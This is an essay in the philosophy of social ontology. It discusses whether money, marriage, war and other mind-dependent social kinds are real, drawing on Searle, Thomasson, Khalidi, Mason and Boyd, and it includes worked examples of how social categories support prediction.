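# Social Kinds: How Categories That Depend on Human Minds Can Be Real, and Whether Moral Concepts Are Among Them

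## What social kinds are and why their reality is disputed

A social kind is a kind of thing that exists only where people interact and have certain mental states, such as beliefs, expectations and intentions. Money, marriage, governments and recessions are the usual examples. Philosophers call the study of social kinds social ontology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018) begins its history with the Sophists of fifth-century Greece, who argued over whether justice, law and language have their source in nature or in custom. The modern dispute is about whether social kinds are real. They have effects that nobody can wish away, and social scientists make predictions about them. Yet they would vanish if people stopped thinking and acting in certain ways, and a long tradition in philosophy treats independence from the mind as the test of whether something is real.

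### Three banknotes

Suppose there are three ten-dollar notes. The first came from the government's printing works and is now in somebody's wallet. The second is a forgery good enough that every shopkeeper who handles it accepts it. The third is genuine, but it slipped behind the press on the day it was printed and nobody has ever thought about it. Intuitively, the first and third notes are money and the forgery is not. Paper and ink cannot explain the difference, since the forgery may match the genuine notes exactly. People's beliefs about each note cannot explain it either, because everybody takes the forgery for money and nobody believes anything about the lost note.

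The lost note is a variant of a case that Khalidi (2015), in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, borrows from the philosopher John Searle, in which a bill falls from the press into a crack in the floorboards. It is still a ten-dollar bill, because people only have to regard the type of note as money, not each piece of paper. Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, turns this into a general principle for concrete institutional things. Something is of an institutional kind K if and only if it meets a set of conditions that people collectively accept as sufficient for being K. For American money, the conditions might include issue by the Bureau of Engraving and Printing. Whether people accept that condition is a fact about their minds, but whether a given note meets it is a fact about the note's history, so the lost note meets it and the forgery does not, however widely the forgery circulates.

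A whole society can be wrong about whether a particular note is money. If a forger dies without telling anyone, people may go on treating his note as money when it is not. But the society's members have some protection against error about what makes notes money, since those conditions hold only because the society accepts them. A visitor from elsewhere lacks this protection and has to discover the conditions. Thomasson contrasts money with gold, whose nature doesn't depend on what people accept. For all anyone knows, every accepted belief about the nature of gold could turn out to be false, including the belief that its atomic number is 79.

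Not everyone agrees that acceptance is what makes something money. *Money on My Mind* (Guala, Noyes and Keil, 2025) sets out the main rival view, popular among scientists, that money is whatever serves as a medium of exchange, a store of value and a unit of account. Cigarettes, stamps and packets of ramen have served as means of exchange in prisons that ban cash, and they could do so whether or not the prisoners recognised them as money. Conversely, people recognise one-cent euro coins as money but rarely pay with them. The three notes are a problem for this view if it is applied to each note separately, because the forgery buys groceries and the lost note has never bought anything. Its defenders can instead apply it to the whole issue of notes, or accept that a forgery is money until somebody detects it.

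Guala and colleagues also tested how ordinary people sort such cases. In the first of four studies, participants read a story in which American society collapses, dollar bills fall out of use, and people trade with cigarettes or shells and later switch from one to the other. Across the studies, participants reliably called cigarettes and shells money only while these worked as a currency. They split over defunct notes and coins, with some fully endorsing calling them money, others fully rejecting it, and few in between. So people judge shells by their present function, but many think an object made to be money stays money after it falls out of use. These findings are about people's concept of money. Whether they are also evidence about money itself depends on the disputed question of whether people's classifying helps to make things money. If the institution instead depends on patterns of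 behaviour that its users misdescribe, their verdicts may be mistaken.

### Kinds, categories and prediction

A *kind* is a grouping in the world whose members share properties for a reason, so we can use the grouping to explain and predict. A *category* is a concept or label, which may or may not pick out a kind. Khalidi (2023) draws this customary distinction in *Natural Kinds*, placing kinds in the world and categories in our language and theories. Phlogiston in chemistry and hysteria in medicine were once working categories, but researchers gave up both. Philosophers often speak of "natural kinds", but "natural" here contrasts with "arbitrary", so the term does not by itself exclude kinds that people have made.

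Khalidi's example of an undisputed kind is lithium-7, the isotope with atomic number 3 and mass number 7. Those two properties causally determine many others, including its characteristic density, melting point and electrical conductivity, so a chemist who has measured the melting point of one pure sample knows what to expect of the next. Philosophers call such a category *projectible*, meaning that what someone learns about some members extends reliably to members not yet observed. More exactly, Khalidi says that a category P is projectible relative to a property Q if and only if one can legitimately infer by induction that a thing is Q from its being P. The category of things with a mass of one kilogram is projectible relative to almost no other property. A laptop and a pineapple may both weigh a kilogram, but from that we can infer only trivialities, such as that each weighs less than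 two kilograms.

Social categories can support predictions about their members. Convention determines who counts as married in a society, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that in many societies unmarried men tend to differ from married men in life expectancy, political views and incarceration rates. None of these features is part of the definition of being unmarried. The differences do not show whether marriage changes men or whether different men marry. An insurer who only wants to forecast deaths may not need to know, but the explanation matters to anyone asking whether unmarried men form a kind, with members that share properties for a reason.

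Findings about a sample extend to new cases only if the category is projectible. A researcher could examine a thousand things that are both round and green, among them apples, unripe oranges and tennis balls, and know nothing about the next one except that it is round and green. A survey of a thousand unmarried men supports conclusions about other unmarried men only if "unmarried man" is a more projectible category. It is hard to say what makes a category projectible, since Nelson Goodman showed that one can construct artificial predicates that past evidence supports as well as it supports familiar ones. For categories in actual use, though, one can check whether the inferences are accurate and examine what causes the properties to occur together.

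### The test of independence from minds

By this standard, money and marriage look like good candidates for reality, but an older requirement raises a difficulty. In *Realism/Anti-Realism*, Devitt divides realism about the everyday world into two commitments. The first is that stones, trees and cats exist, and the second is that they do not depend for their existence or nature on "the cognitive activities and capacities of our minds". Idealists, the traditional opponents of realism, have mostly accepted that stones exist but denied that they are independent of minds. If the second commitment is made a test for any kind of thing, only what does not depend on minds is real. *Local realism and anti-realism* uses the economy as an example. An official inquiry into the economy may be perfectly unbiased, but realism about the economy also requires the economy to exist independently of our minds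 and mental states.

Something is *mind-dependent* if it could not exist without mental states, whether or not those states are about the thing itself. A recession, for example, needs people who buy, sell and hold expectations, but it can happen in a society where nobody has the idea of a recession.

Money clearly fails the test of mind-independence. Without mental states, there would be printed paper but no accepted conditions for it to meet to count as money. Marriage also fails because, on Thomasson's description, the couple, the official and the witnesses must all accept that the couple are getting married. Gender is more contested, since philosophers disagree about whether it is biological, socially constructed or an illusion. If being a woman or a man in a given society depends even partly on how other people treat someone, gender depends on minds to that extent.

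Yet these things have effects. A customer who offers an American shop something other than dollars, even something valuable, will usually leave without the goods. Cultural limits on the preferences boys may express can help explain why boys play with trucks. It is hard to see how something unreal could have such effects. Anyone who accepts both the test and the effects must therefore explain in what sense something can be unreal and still affect what happens.

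Devitt does not conclude that money is unreal. Thomasson quotes an earlier book of his in which he grants that tools and social entities depend on us, but calls this dependence "uninteresting" because realists are concerned with the rest of the world. She replies that it is interesting because it changes what people can be ignorant of and mistaken about. Khalidi goes further and rejects mind-independence as a criterion of reality. Searle is more conciliatory. He accepts that money is subjective in one sense but denies that this makes facts about money a matter of opinion.

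### Searle's two senses of "subjective"

Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, asks how there can be plain facts about "things that exist only because we believe them to exist", such as money and marriage. He answers that "objective" and "subjective" each have two senses, which people confuse.

In the epistemic sense, "subjective" and "objective" describe judgments. "Rembrandt is a better artist than Rubens" is epistemically subjective because its truth depends on the attitudes and feelings of those who make or hear the judgment. "Rembrandt lived in Amsterdam during the year 1632" is epistemically objective because nobody's feelings affect whether it is true. Searle allows that this contrast is a matter of degree. In the ontological sense, the same words describe how things exist. A pain is ontologically subjective because it exists only when some subject feels it, while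 a mountain is ontologically objective because it would exist even if no one perceived it.

The two distinctions cut across each other, as Searle's own examples show:

| | Judgment that is a matter of fact | Judgment that depends on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| **Thing that exists without minds** | Mount Everest has snow and ice near the summit | Mount Everest is more beautiful than Mount Whitney |
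| **Thing that exists only through minds** | This piece of paper is a five-dollar bill | This restaurant is elegant |

The banknotes belong in the lower left cell. Money would not exist without minds, but a bank clerk can investigate whether a note is forged, and his wishes don't affect the answer. Similarly, an object is a screwdriver only because people made it as one or use it as one, but whether it is a screwdriver is a fact that can be checked.

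Khalidi doubts Searle's claim that money can be ontologically subjective while facts about it are objective. Sherlock Holmes clearly exists only in thought, and it is not an objective fact about the world that he lived at 221B Baker Street. If money were subjective in the same way, facts about money should not be objective either. This objection has force against anyone who takes "ontologically subjective" to mean "made up", but Searle's definition is wider and includes pains. It is clearly a fact that somebody has a pain in the lower back, so a thing can depend on minds for its existence without facts about it being fictional. The objection does show that the term covers pains, banknotes and perhaps fictional detectives without explaining how they differ.

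### From money to morality

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Hume extended the idea of convention in 1740 to cover moral matters such as justice and promises, as well as money, property and government. Many people are willing to say that a dollar has value only because people treat it as valuable, but not that cruelty is wrong only because people treat it as wrong.

They are defending moral realism. In its robust form, it holds that some moral claims are true and that their truth is stance-independent. A claim is *stance-independent* when it is true or false regardless of what anyone believes or feels about it, or would believe or feel under ideal reflection. This last condition rules out the view that cruelty is wrong because calm and fully informed people would condemn it, since that view still makes cruelty's wrongness depend on a stance, even if nobody has taken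 that stance yet.

Stance-independence differs from mind-independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* points out that minds could not exist without minds, but their existence does not depend on what people believe about it. A moral realist can reason the same way about cruelty. It would not exist in a world without minds, but the realist holds that in this world it is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it.

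Stance-independence is also a stronger condition than the objectivity Searle finds in money. One clerk's opinion cannot change whether a note is a ten-dollar bill, but if the whole society stopped accepting notes of that issue as money, the note would in time stop being one. A robust realist denies that cruelty could stop being wrong because a society stopped regarding it as wrong.

There is some reason to think that moral concepts could be real in the way money is. Someone who learns that a community counts an act as breaking a promise can often predict resentment, loss of trust and a demand for amends. If there is a reason such predictions hold up, "promise-breaking" picks out a kind in that community. A child, an anthropologist or a neural network trained on human writing could then learn the kind, and could be right or wrong about whether a new case belongs to it. But in slave-holding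 societies, an observer who knew which people counted as someone else's property could also have predicted who would be sold, who would inherit and whom the courts would punish. Even if all those predictions were correct, they would not show that owning a person is morally permissible.

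## How to tell in what way a kind depends on minds, and whether that makes it unreal

Money, recessions and permanent residents all depend on minds, but in different ways. A country can be in recession without anyone there knowing what a recession is, whereas nobody can be a permanent resident unless some official has decided that she is one. Khalidi sorts such cases with two questions:

1. Does the existence of the kind depend on people having attitudes towards it?
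2. Does the existence of each instance depend on people having the attitude that it is an instance of the kind?

By "attitudes" he means beliefs and other mental states that represent the kind. Someone with an attitude towards money in this sense need not want money or approve of it. The answers give three classes:

| Must people have attitudes towards the kind? | Must people regard each instance as an instance? | Examples |
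|---|---|---|
| No | No | Recession, racism |
| Yes | No | Money, war |
| Yes | Yes | Permanent resident, prime minister |

There is no fourth class, because people cannot regard something as an instance of a kind without having the kind in mind.

For the first class, Khalidi draws on Thomasson's objection to Searle, that many social kinds do not require anyone to have thoughts about the kind itself. Racism, like recession, is an example. It requires people who hold members of another group in contempt, but the racists may deny that they do, and their victims may have no word for it.

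Searle later accepted the point about recessions, but called them "systematic fallouts" of kinds such as money that people do have to represent. Khalidi finds this plausible for recessions and leaves open whether it holds for every kind in the first class. Searle still placed racism in the second class, because racists assign other people a status, and a status exists only if somebody represents it. Khalidi replies that racists have to represent race, not racism. This seems right, since a person can treat others as members of a lower race without classifying his own conduct as racist.

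### An undeclared war

War is harder to place. Searle held that part of being a war is being thought to be one, which would put war in the third class with prime ministers. He imagined a cocktail party for everyone in Paris that gets out of hand and kills more people than the Battle of Austerlitz. He thought it would still be a party, not a war.

Khalidi answers with an invented case. Soldiers from Ruritania and Lusitania skirmish on their border. Neither country declares war, but the fighting escalates and drags on, and nobody at the time considers it a war. A historian later concludes from the number of troops, the casualties and the length of the fighting that the two countries were at war. If she can be right, a conflict can be a war without anybody regarding it as one, so the answer to the second question is no. Khalidi's answer to the first question is yes. War is violence that people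 plan and conduct according to rules, even if they often break them, and he doubts that people could have such rules without the idea of war or something close to it. War therefore belongs in the second class with money.

Both answers are open to challenge. Two clans might plan raids and keep truces with no ideas beyond revenge and truce. If those ideas are not close enough to the idea of war, but the raids are still wars, then war belongs in the first class. The historian may also be applying her own concept to the past rather than discovering anything. Khalidi himself makes this sort of objection about Pericles, who dominated Athenian politics for decades. He says Pericles was a prime minister only figuratively, because Athens had no such office, however much influence Pericles had. Khalidi treats war differently because troops and casualties help to make a conflict a war, and these were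 present whatever anybody called the fighting.

Permanent residence is closer to what Searle had in mind. An official may wrongly believe that an applicant has a criminal record, but the official's decision usually still determines whether she is a permanent resident.

### What a whole society can get wrong

The way a kind depends on minds affects what people can fail to know about it. Thomasson states two principles that hold for kinds such as gold. According to the Ignorance Principle, everyone could remain ignorant of all the conditions that determine the kind's nature. According to the Error Principle, everything people accept about its nature could be wrong. She says a kind has *natural boundaries* when both principles hold.

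Neither principle holds for money within the society that uses it. The Error Principle fails because, on her view, a society makes conditions sufficient for being money by accepting them as sufficient. The Ignorance Principle fails because money cannot exist unless the society accepts some such condition, so the society cannot be completely ignorant of what makes things money.

This protection from error covers only the conditions that people accept as sufficient. It does not cover conditions they take to be merely necessary, or their other beliefs about money. It belongs to the society collectively, so a particular member may not know the conditions. People may also be mistaken about why the conditions hold. They may think that God established their king, when their own acceptance did. People have no such protection from error about recessions, which can occur without anybody accepting any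 conditions for them, so a whole society could go through a recession without ever knowing it.

Khalidi argues that even with conventional kinds, everyone can be wrong about an instance. For example, everyone at a political fundraiser that raises no funds may fail to realise that it is really a cocktail party. The guests at Searle's party in Paris may all insist that it was a party, but a judge may correctly find that it was a brawl. Thomasson can accept most of this. The protection from error she describes concerns the conditions for belonging to a kind, and people can still be wrong about whether a given thing meets them, as they are when a forged note circulates as money.

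The two views conflict only when something meets a condition that people accept as sufficient. Khalidi considers two countries that declare war but settle their dispute by diplomacy before anyone fires a shot, and he suggests that it may be perverse to call this a war. If the countries accepted a declaration as sufficient, then Thomasson's view, applied to war, implies that there was a war. She could reply that they never accepted a declaration alone as sufficient and always assumed there would be fighting too. That reply is reasonable, but if people can be wrong about which conditions they accept, their protection from error matters less in practice than it first appears.

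### Causal and constitutive dependence

None of this yet shows whether money is real. Devitt requires that real things not depend on our minds for their existence or nature, but this requirement does not distinguish two kinds of dependence. Something depends *causally* on minds when mental states help bring it about. It depends *constitutively* on minds when certain mental states are part of what it is for the thing to exist or to belong to its kind.

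Polyethylene depends causally on minds, because chemists worked out how to make it, but a sheet of polyethylene would stay what it is if everyone forgot about it. A banknote also depends causally on minds, because somebody designed it, but it is money only because people accept notes of its type. Their acceptance does not cause the paper to become money the way heat causes ice to melt. Thomasson calls this relation logical dependence, because we can discover it by analysing the concept of money, whereas we would have to investigate the world to find out who first made polyethylene.

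Defenders of the mind-independence test can use this distinction to repair it by saying that only constitutive dependence on minds, not causal dependence, makes something unreal. Richard Boyd, a philosopher of science, drew the line in roughly this way. He argued that a realist can accept that scientists' theories affect the world, but must deny that adopting a theory also helps to constitute the causal powers of the things scientists study.

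### Testing the repairs

A test of reality should give the right answers about clear cases before anyone uses it to decide a disputed case such as money. Most people would say that einsteinium, dogs and pains are real and that unicorns are not. People's minds had some part in all four. For example, chemists know einsteinium, the element with atomic number 99, from samples that people have produced, and dogs owe many of their features to human breeders. The test in its original form therefore gets only unicorns right.

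The causal repair allows einsteinium and dogs to count as real. Human intentions helped to bring both about, but an atom of einsteinium consists of particles and a dog of flesh and bone. The repair fails for pains, however, because they are mental states. Khalidi argues that if minds constitute unicorns, they constitute pains too. He also objects that nobody has clearly explained the notion of constitution the repair relies on.

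Trager (2023) discusses Khalidi's later work in an undergraduate essay, *Mind-Independence, Real Natural Kinds, and Unification Principles*. According to Trager, Khalidi suggests that minds help to constitute the drug Ritalin because chemists designed it to affect human mental states. Trager disagrees, and he seems to be right. The drug's effect on minds explains why people make it, but not what its molecules are.

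A second repair is to treat a kind as unreal if it could not have existed without minds (*necessary* dependence), but not if it merely happens to depend on them (*contingent* dependence). Einsteinium might have formed somewhere without human help, and an animal like the dog might have evolved in a world without people, so their dependence is contingent. Pains could not exist without minds, so they would also be unreal under this repair.

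Khalidi assumes that the second repair handles unicorns correctly because they could not have existed without minds. This is doubtful. If a unicorn is a character in human stories, it could not have existed without storytellers. If it is a horse-like animal with a single horn, evolution might have produced one in a world without minds, so the repaired test gives no reason to call unicorns unreal.

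Trager describes a third repair, which counts a kind as unreal only if minds must continually sustain it. Einsteinium atoms do not need anyone's attention once they exist, and dogs would survive if people lost all their beliefs about dogs. The test again counts pains as unreal, because a pain lasts only as long as somebody feels it. Khalidi objects that the test counts fairies as real, because there have never been any fairies for minds to sustain. The same objection applies to unicorns.

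| Version of the test | Einsteinium | Dogs | Pains | Unicorns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dependence on minds | Unreal (wrong) | Unreal (wrong) | Unreal (wrong) | Unreal |
| Causal dependence is harmless | Real | Real | Unreal (wrong) | Unreal |
| Contingent dependence is harmless | Real | Real | Unreal (wrong) | Unreal (doubtful) |
| Dependence is harmless if minds need not sustain the kind | Real | Real | Unreal (wrong) | Real (wrong) |

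A simpler reason not to count unicorns as real is that there are none. People's ideas of unicorns depend on minds, but an idea of a unicorn is not a unicorn. Devitt's first commitment, that the things in question exist, already excludes unicorns, so a realist does not need the second commitment to rule them out. Trager similarly doubts that we would call a kind real if it had no members.

Khalidi concludes that mind-dependence is a "red herring" in debates about which kinds are real. Tigers, larvae and metabolism could not exist without life, but nobody thinks them less real for that. Minds are also part of nature, so he sees no reason to treat dependence on minds differently. This analogy counts against the view that any dependence on minds makes a kind less real. It is less effective against the more specific objection that people can make something money by accepting it as money, because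 living things cannot make something a tiger by accepting it as one.

### Mason's two tasks

Even though these repairs fail, some other form of dependence could still make social kinds unreal. In *Against Social Kind Anti-Realism*, Mason (2020) sets out two tasks for anyone who argues that one does. The *Dependence Task* is to identify a way in which social kinds actually depend on mental states. The *Anti-Realist Task* is to show that depending on mental states in this way makes a kind unreal. Many people who argue for anti-realism complete the first task, or seem to, and take the second for granted.

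It is also unclear what "unreal" is supposed to mean. The anti-realists whom Mason criticises do not deny that money exists. They accept that it is true that bills from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing are money and false that blue gym socks are. They also mean more than that money is not fundamental, since they count water as real and it is not fundamental either. They mostly rely on metaphors, saying that social kinds are not "out there" or that people project them onto the world. Mason does not think these metaphors amount to a clear thesis, but she examines four relations that might give them some content.

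The first is the relation that collective acceptance theories describe. Something is money only if people accept conditions for being money. But a thing can be unable to exist without another and still not depend on it. If numbers exist necessarily, as many philosophers believe, then marriages exist only if the number two exists, yet no marriage depends on the number two. Similarly, a dollar bill and the set whose only member is that bill cannot exist without each other, but the set depends on the bill and not the other way around. The fact that one thing cannot exist without another is evidence that it depends on the other, but for Mason it does not establish this.

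An anti-realist can instead use *grounding*, the relation between a fact and the facts in virtue of which it holds. A bill would then be money in virtue of people accepting certain conditions. This may well complete the Dependence Task, but not the other task. Somebody knows that Sacramento is the capital of California partly in virtue of believing it, but it does not follow that anything in this case is unreal.

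A bolder proposal is that people determine the *essence* of money, meaning the properties that make money the kind it is. Mason replies that this confuses a kind with a word. If money is essentially a common medium of exchange and a measure and store of value, a society could still apply the word "money" to things that are essentially yellow and need not serve as a medium of exchange. Its members would be using the same word for a different kind, rather than giving money a different essence. Conventions determine which objects are money, and whether anything is, but on Mason's view they do not determine what it is to be money.

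The fourth relation comes from the philosopher Ásta, who holds that other people's attitudes confer some properties on a person. For example, someone becomes a permanent resident because an official declares that she may live and work in the country indefinitely. Mason is willing to suppose that such kinds depend on minds, but denies that this makes them unreal. Some philosophers compare conferred properties to redness, understood as a disposition to produce a certain sensation in people. A glass's disposition to shatter is real, and Mason sees no reason why a disposition should be less real when it produces a psychological response.

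Mason concludes that each proposal fails at least one of the tasks, so there is no good reason to think that social kinds are unreal because they depend on minds. She adds that this does not prove they are real, since they might be unreal for some other reason. An anti-realist might also find a fifth relation, because Mason examines the main proposals without ruling out others.

### The anti-realist's best reply

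The best candidate test comes from Thomasson's idea of natural boundaries. Instead of claiming that dependence on minds makes something unreal, an anti-realist can say that a kind is real only if its boundaries do not depend on where people accept that they lie. Einsteinium passes because nobody's opinion settles what counts as einsteinium. Dogs pass too, because breeders did not change them by agreeing on a definition. Thomasson observes that mental states are plausibly kinds about which everybody could be ignorant or wrong, even though they cannot exist without minds, so the test can count pains as real. Unicorns fail either because storytellers decide what counts as one or because there are none. The test also separates social kinds from one another, since recessions pass and money fails.

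This test handles the undisputed cases better than any of the earlier repairs. It also explains why money seems "made up" in a way that gold and pain do not. Mason would object that acceptance settles which objects are money, not the nature of money. The anti-realist can grant this and say instead that a kind is unreal if people decide what belongs to it by accepting conditions for membership.

It is harder to say what calling a kind "unreal" adds. Mason points out that defining "real" as "mind-independent" makes anti-realism true but uninteresting, and the new test could have the same problem. People decide some of the truths about money, as Thomasson argues, but accepting conditions for what counts as money does not determine what money does. A government can decide which notes are legal currency and still be badly wrong about what will happen to prices if it prints more. If "unreal" only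 means that people set the conditions for membership, then money is unreal, but it can still have causes, effects and properties that nobody has discovered.

Mason counts Thomasson among the anti-realists about institutional kinds such as money. But Thomasson warns that denying that a kind meets the realist's criteria does not mean denying that things of that kind exist. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how to use the word "real". Their substantive disagreement is about what people can discover about their own institutions.

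### Properties that people join by decree

A category can be independent of minds without being a real kind, as the category of things with a mass of one kilogram shows. Khalidi's test is whether something other than convention connects the properties that the members share. *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks* (Khalidi 2018) develops this into an account on which core causal properties give rise to further ones. On this account, some social categories may be kinds, while some purely conventional ones are not.

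In the third class, Khalidi expects to find categories that are not real kinds. Suppose that a legislature requires permanent residents to be able to swim 100 metres underwater. Permanent residents would then share this ability, but only because the law required it. Khalidi remarks that no sociologist would receive a grant to study the link between permanent residence and underwater swimming, although one might want to know why the legislators imposed the rule. Discovering that most permanent residents live in cities would be different, because no rule requires them to. A category created by decree can come to have causal connections that the rules don't stipulate, and Khalidi allows that it might then become a real kind.

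The reverse can also happen. In ancient Athens, permanent residents known as metics probably traded, served in the army and stayed out of politics before the constitution of Cleisthenes formalised their status in 508/7 BCE. The law then turned these patterns, which custom and prejudice had produced, into conditions of that status. Khalidi suggests that the category may have moved from the second class to the third, or may belong partly to each.

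In the swimming example, the law requires permanent residents to be able to swim a certain distance, but whether they can depends on whether officials test them properly. Because the officials' decision usually settles who is a resident, some residents may be poor swimmers, and a sociologist could reasonably study how often that happens. Khalidi is right that nobody needs research to learn what the law requires, but enforcing the law is a causal process, and it may give the members of a conventional category properties in common.

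His second question also probably does not reliably identify the categories that fail. A society can decree what counts as its currency as freely as it decrees who counts as a resident, yet money is in the second class because an individual note can be money without anyone recognising it as such. Thomasson considers this difference superficial. In both cases people accept general conditions, and for some kinds one of those conditions is that somebody must recognise the particular instance. If she is right, a category's place in the table does not settle whether it is a real kind. We still have to find out which of its properties people have joined by rule and which occur together for other reasons.

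## How to test whether a social category supports prediction

People who learn that a couple are married usually expect other things to be true of them, perhaps that they share a budget and name each other in their wills. If these expectations are accurate, there should be some reason why these properties occur together. That reason determines whether the expectations will hold for couples nobody has observed yet.

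### A thousand adults

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 400 are married. A researcher asks all 1,000 whether they share a budget with a partner and whether they have named a partner as heir.

| | Adults | Share a budget | Name the partner as heir |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Married** | 400 | 360 (90%) | 320 (80%) |
| **Unmarried** | 600 | 90 (15%) | 60 (10%) |
| **Everyone** | 1,000 | 450 (45%) | 380 (38%) |

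If the researcher picks one of these adults at random, there is a 38% chance that the person has named a partner as heir. Now suppose she learns only that the person shares a budget. Of the 450 people who do, 360 are married, so there is an 80% chance that this person is married and a 20% chance that they are not. Married people name their partner 80% of the time and unmarried people 10% of the time, so the chance of a named heir becomes:

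0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.66

Learning that the person shares a budget has raised the chance from 38% to 66%. If the person did not share one, the chance would fall to about 15%.

The calculation assumes that the two traits are independent given marital status, meaning that once the researcher knows whether someone is married, also knowing about the budget does not help her predict the will. The totals in the table do not show whether this is true. Of the married people, 40 have no shared budget and 80 have not named their partner, so at least 280 have a shared budget and have named their partner. If nobody else did both, the figure would be 280 out of 450, or 62%. With the largest overlap possible given the totals, it would be 84%. The researcher can find the true figure by counting the people who do both.

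So marital status connects two facts that otherwise have no obvious connection. But these figures cover only one town and do not explain the connection.

### Boyd's property clusters

Richard Boyd's theory of homeostatic property clusters is the best-known explanation of why properties occur together. A *homeostatic property cluster* is a set of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. The name comes from homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature and chemistry steady. Boyd applied the theory to biological species and to moral goodness.

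The cluster is a loose set of properties. For marriage it might include living together, sharing a budget, naming each other as heirs and spending holidays with each other's relatives. A couple need not have all of these, and there may be no single property that every couple has. *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism* makes "tend to occur together" more exact by using information theory, which measures how much one fact reduces uncertainty about another. On a standard measure of this kind, learning whether someone in the town shares a budget removes about a fifth of the uncertainty about their will.

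The mechanism is whatever produces the properties and restores them when something disturbs them. Khalidi gives the example of a living cell, whose parts store DNA, build proteins and supply energy so that the cell keeps its usual properties. For marriage, the mechanism might be tax offices, banks and relatives. If a husband and wife separate their finances, the tax office may go on assessing them jointly, and their parents may ask what is wrong. These pressures make the couple more likely to combine their finances again.

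Because the mechanism does not always succeed, a kind can have members that lack some of its typical properties. The 40 married people without a shared budget, for example, are still married. On Boyd's view, there may also be no fixed number of properties a member must have, so some cases are borderline. An unmarried couple who have lived together for twenty years, with one bank account and matching wills, may have most of the properties that make marriage useful for prediction, even though the law can say exactly who is married.

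Finally, the category has to fit the inferences that people in some discipline want to make. Boyd used the term *accommodation* for the way researchers adjust their categories to match the causes that make their inferences succeed. A demographer studying household spending may do best to count the long-term unmarried couple with married people. But a lawyer advising on inheritance may have to count the couple separately, because a court would treat them differently from a married couple if one partner died without a will.

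The philosopher Ian Hacking objected that loose clusters of this sort are not facts about nature, because people acting together decide what belongs in them. He also argued that social categories are unsuitable because people change in response to how others classify them. Boyd replies in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991) by returning to a difficulty in John Locke. Locke held that people sort substances into kinds by definitions they make themselves. Boyd points out that if the definition of a kind is arbitrary, then even if every sample so far has behaved in a certain way, we have no reason to expect, or even to guess, that the next one will.

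Boyd concludes that anyone who wants reliable predictions has to find out which definition of a kind fits the causes. He thinks this is as true of social kinds as of chemical ones, provided that the kind matters to induction or explanation. If a researcher defined "married" to include everyone who has ever attended a wedding, she would lose most of her ability to predict budgets. Boyd's argument shows that if a category supports reliable predictions, the people who use it did not create that reliability by agreeing on a definition, but it does not show that any particular social category is a kind.

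### Khalidi's causal networks

Khalidi agrees that causes hold the properties of a kind together, but he thinks requiring a mechanism is too strict. As far as anyone knows, an electron has no inner workings that produce its mass and charge. The same kind can also depend on different mechanisms. Whether an embryo develops as female or male depends mainly on the X and Y chromosomes in humans, but on temperature in many reptiles. If each kind required a single type of mechanism, it would be hard to count female humans and female reptiles as members of one kind.

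In *Natural Categories and Human Kinds*, Khalidi (2013) proposes instead that a kind is a *node in a causal network*. In a diagram of the network, points represent properties and arrows run from causes to effects. A kind is a point, or a small group of points, from which many arrows lead. Its core properties produce further properties when the background conditions are right. The network also has to recur, so the French Revolution is not a kind, although revolutions might be. On this basis, Khalidi argues that there can be kinds in the social sciences as well as the natural sciences.

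An example shows how Khalidi's view differs from Boyd's. Suppose evicted tenants in a city usually have to move to the outskirts. The longer journey makes them late for work, and many lose their jobs. Someone who learns that a tenant was evicted last month can predict the move, the lateness and the greater risk of unemployment. On Khalidi's view, "recently evicted tenant" is a good candidate for a kind, because one event reliably sets off a chain of others. But if an evicted tenant finds a flat near her workplace, nothing pushes her back into the usual pattern. On a strict reading, Boyd's theory requires a mechanism that does this, so the category does not pick out a homeostatic property cluster.

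Boyd did not always read the theory so strictly. Khalidi quotes a passage in which Boyd allows that a cluster may hold together simply because some of its properties make the others more likely. By that standard, the category of evicted tenants would qualify. Magnus argues in *NK≠HPC* that the theory other philosophers adopted under Boyd's name differs from Boyd's own. According to Khalidi, Boyd's final paper on the subject also denied that all natural kinds are homeostatic property clusters. So Khalidi disagrees mainly with the popular version of the theory.

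The difference still matters to a researcher because chains and shared mechanisms produce different patterns in the data. In the city, eviction leads to job loss by lengthening the journey to work. If that is the only way it does so, evicted tenants who stay near their work should keep their jobs about as often as people who were never evicted. In the town, the 66% figure is based on the assumption that marriage affects budgets and wills separately. If sharing a budget also prompts couples to make wills, married people who share a budget should name their partner more often than married people who do not, and the figure will be higher than 66%.

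Khalidi's view is the better guide to whether a category supports prediction at all, because it doesn't rule out useful categories such as the evicted tenants. But predictions are likely to last longer when a mechanism restores the category's properties after a disturbance. Without one, a new bus route might be enough to break the link between eviction and unemployment.

### How social roles keep categories stable

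Unlike cells, married people need not be alike because of a mechanism inside them. In *Social Constructionism, Social Roles, and Stability* (2003), the philosopher Ron Mallon proposes social roles as another source of stability. Roughly, a social role exists when people have a label for a group, share a set of beliefs about its members, and know that others share these beliefs. People then treat the group's members in similar ways, and the members take this treatment into account when they decide what to do.

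In the town, for example, a landlord might offer a married couple one tenancy agreement, and a bank might offer them a joint account. The landlord and the bank clerk only have to know what most couples will ask for, and may have no opinion about how married people ought to live. The spouses know what others expect, and accepting a joint account takes less effort than explaining why they want separate ones. If most couples accept, the next clerk has good reason to expect that other couples will too.

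This explains how a category can support predictions about people with very different characters, and it suggests where those predictions should fail. A married couple who move to a country where banks and landlords treat spouses as unrelated people may keep their habits for a while, but the people around them will no longer reinforce those habits. A researcher could test the explanation by comparing couples who moved to such a country with couples who stayed.

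### What happens when the law changes

Now suppose 80% of married people in the town name their partner as heir because the law gives a surviving spouse nothing without a will. The government then changes the law so that the whole estate goes to the surviving spouse automatically. Married people no longer need a will for this purpose, and the share who name their partner falls to 20%. Nothing else changes.

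| Prediction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A married person shares a budget | 90% | 90% |
| A person who shares a budget is married | 80% | 80% |
| A married person names the partner as heir | 80% | 20% |
| A person who shares a budget names the partner as heir | 66% | 18% |
| Any adult names the partner as heir | 38% | 14% |

Before the new law, learning that someone shares a budget raised the chance of a named heir by 28 percentage points. Now it raises that chance by only four, although the law has nothing to do with budgets. The inference from budget to will depended on a link between marriage and wills, and the law removed most of the reason for that link. The link between marriage and budgets has a different cause, so it remains.

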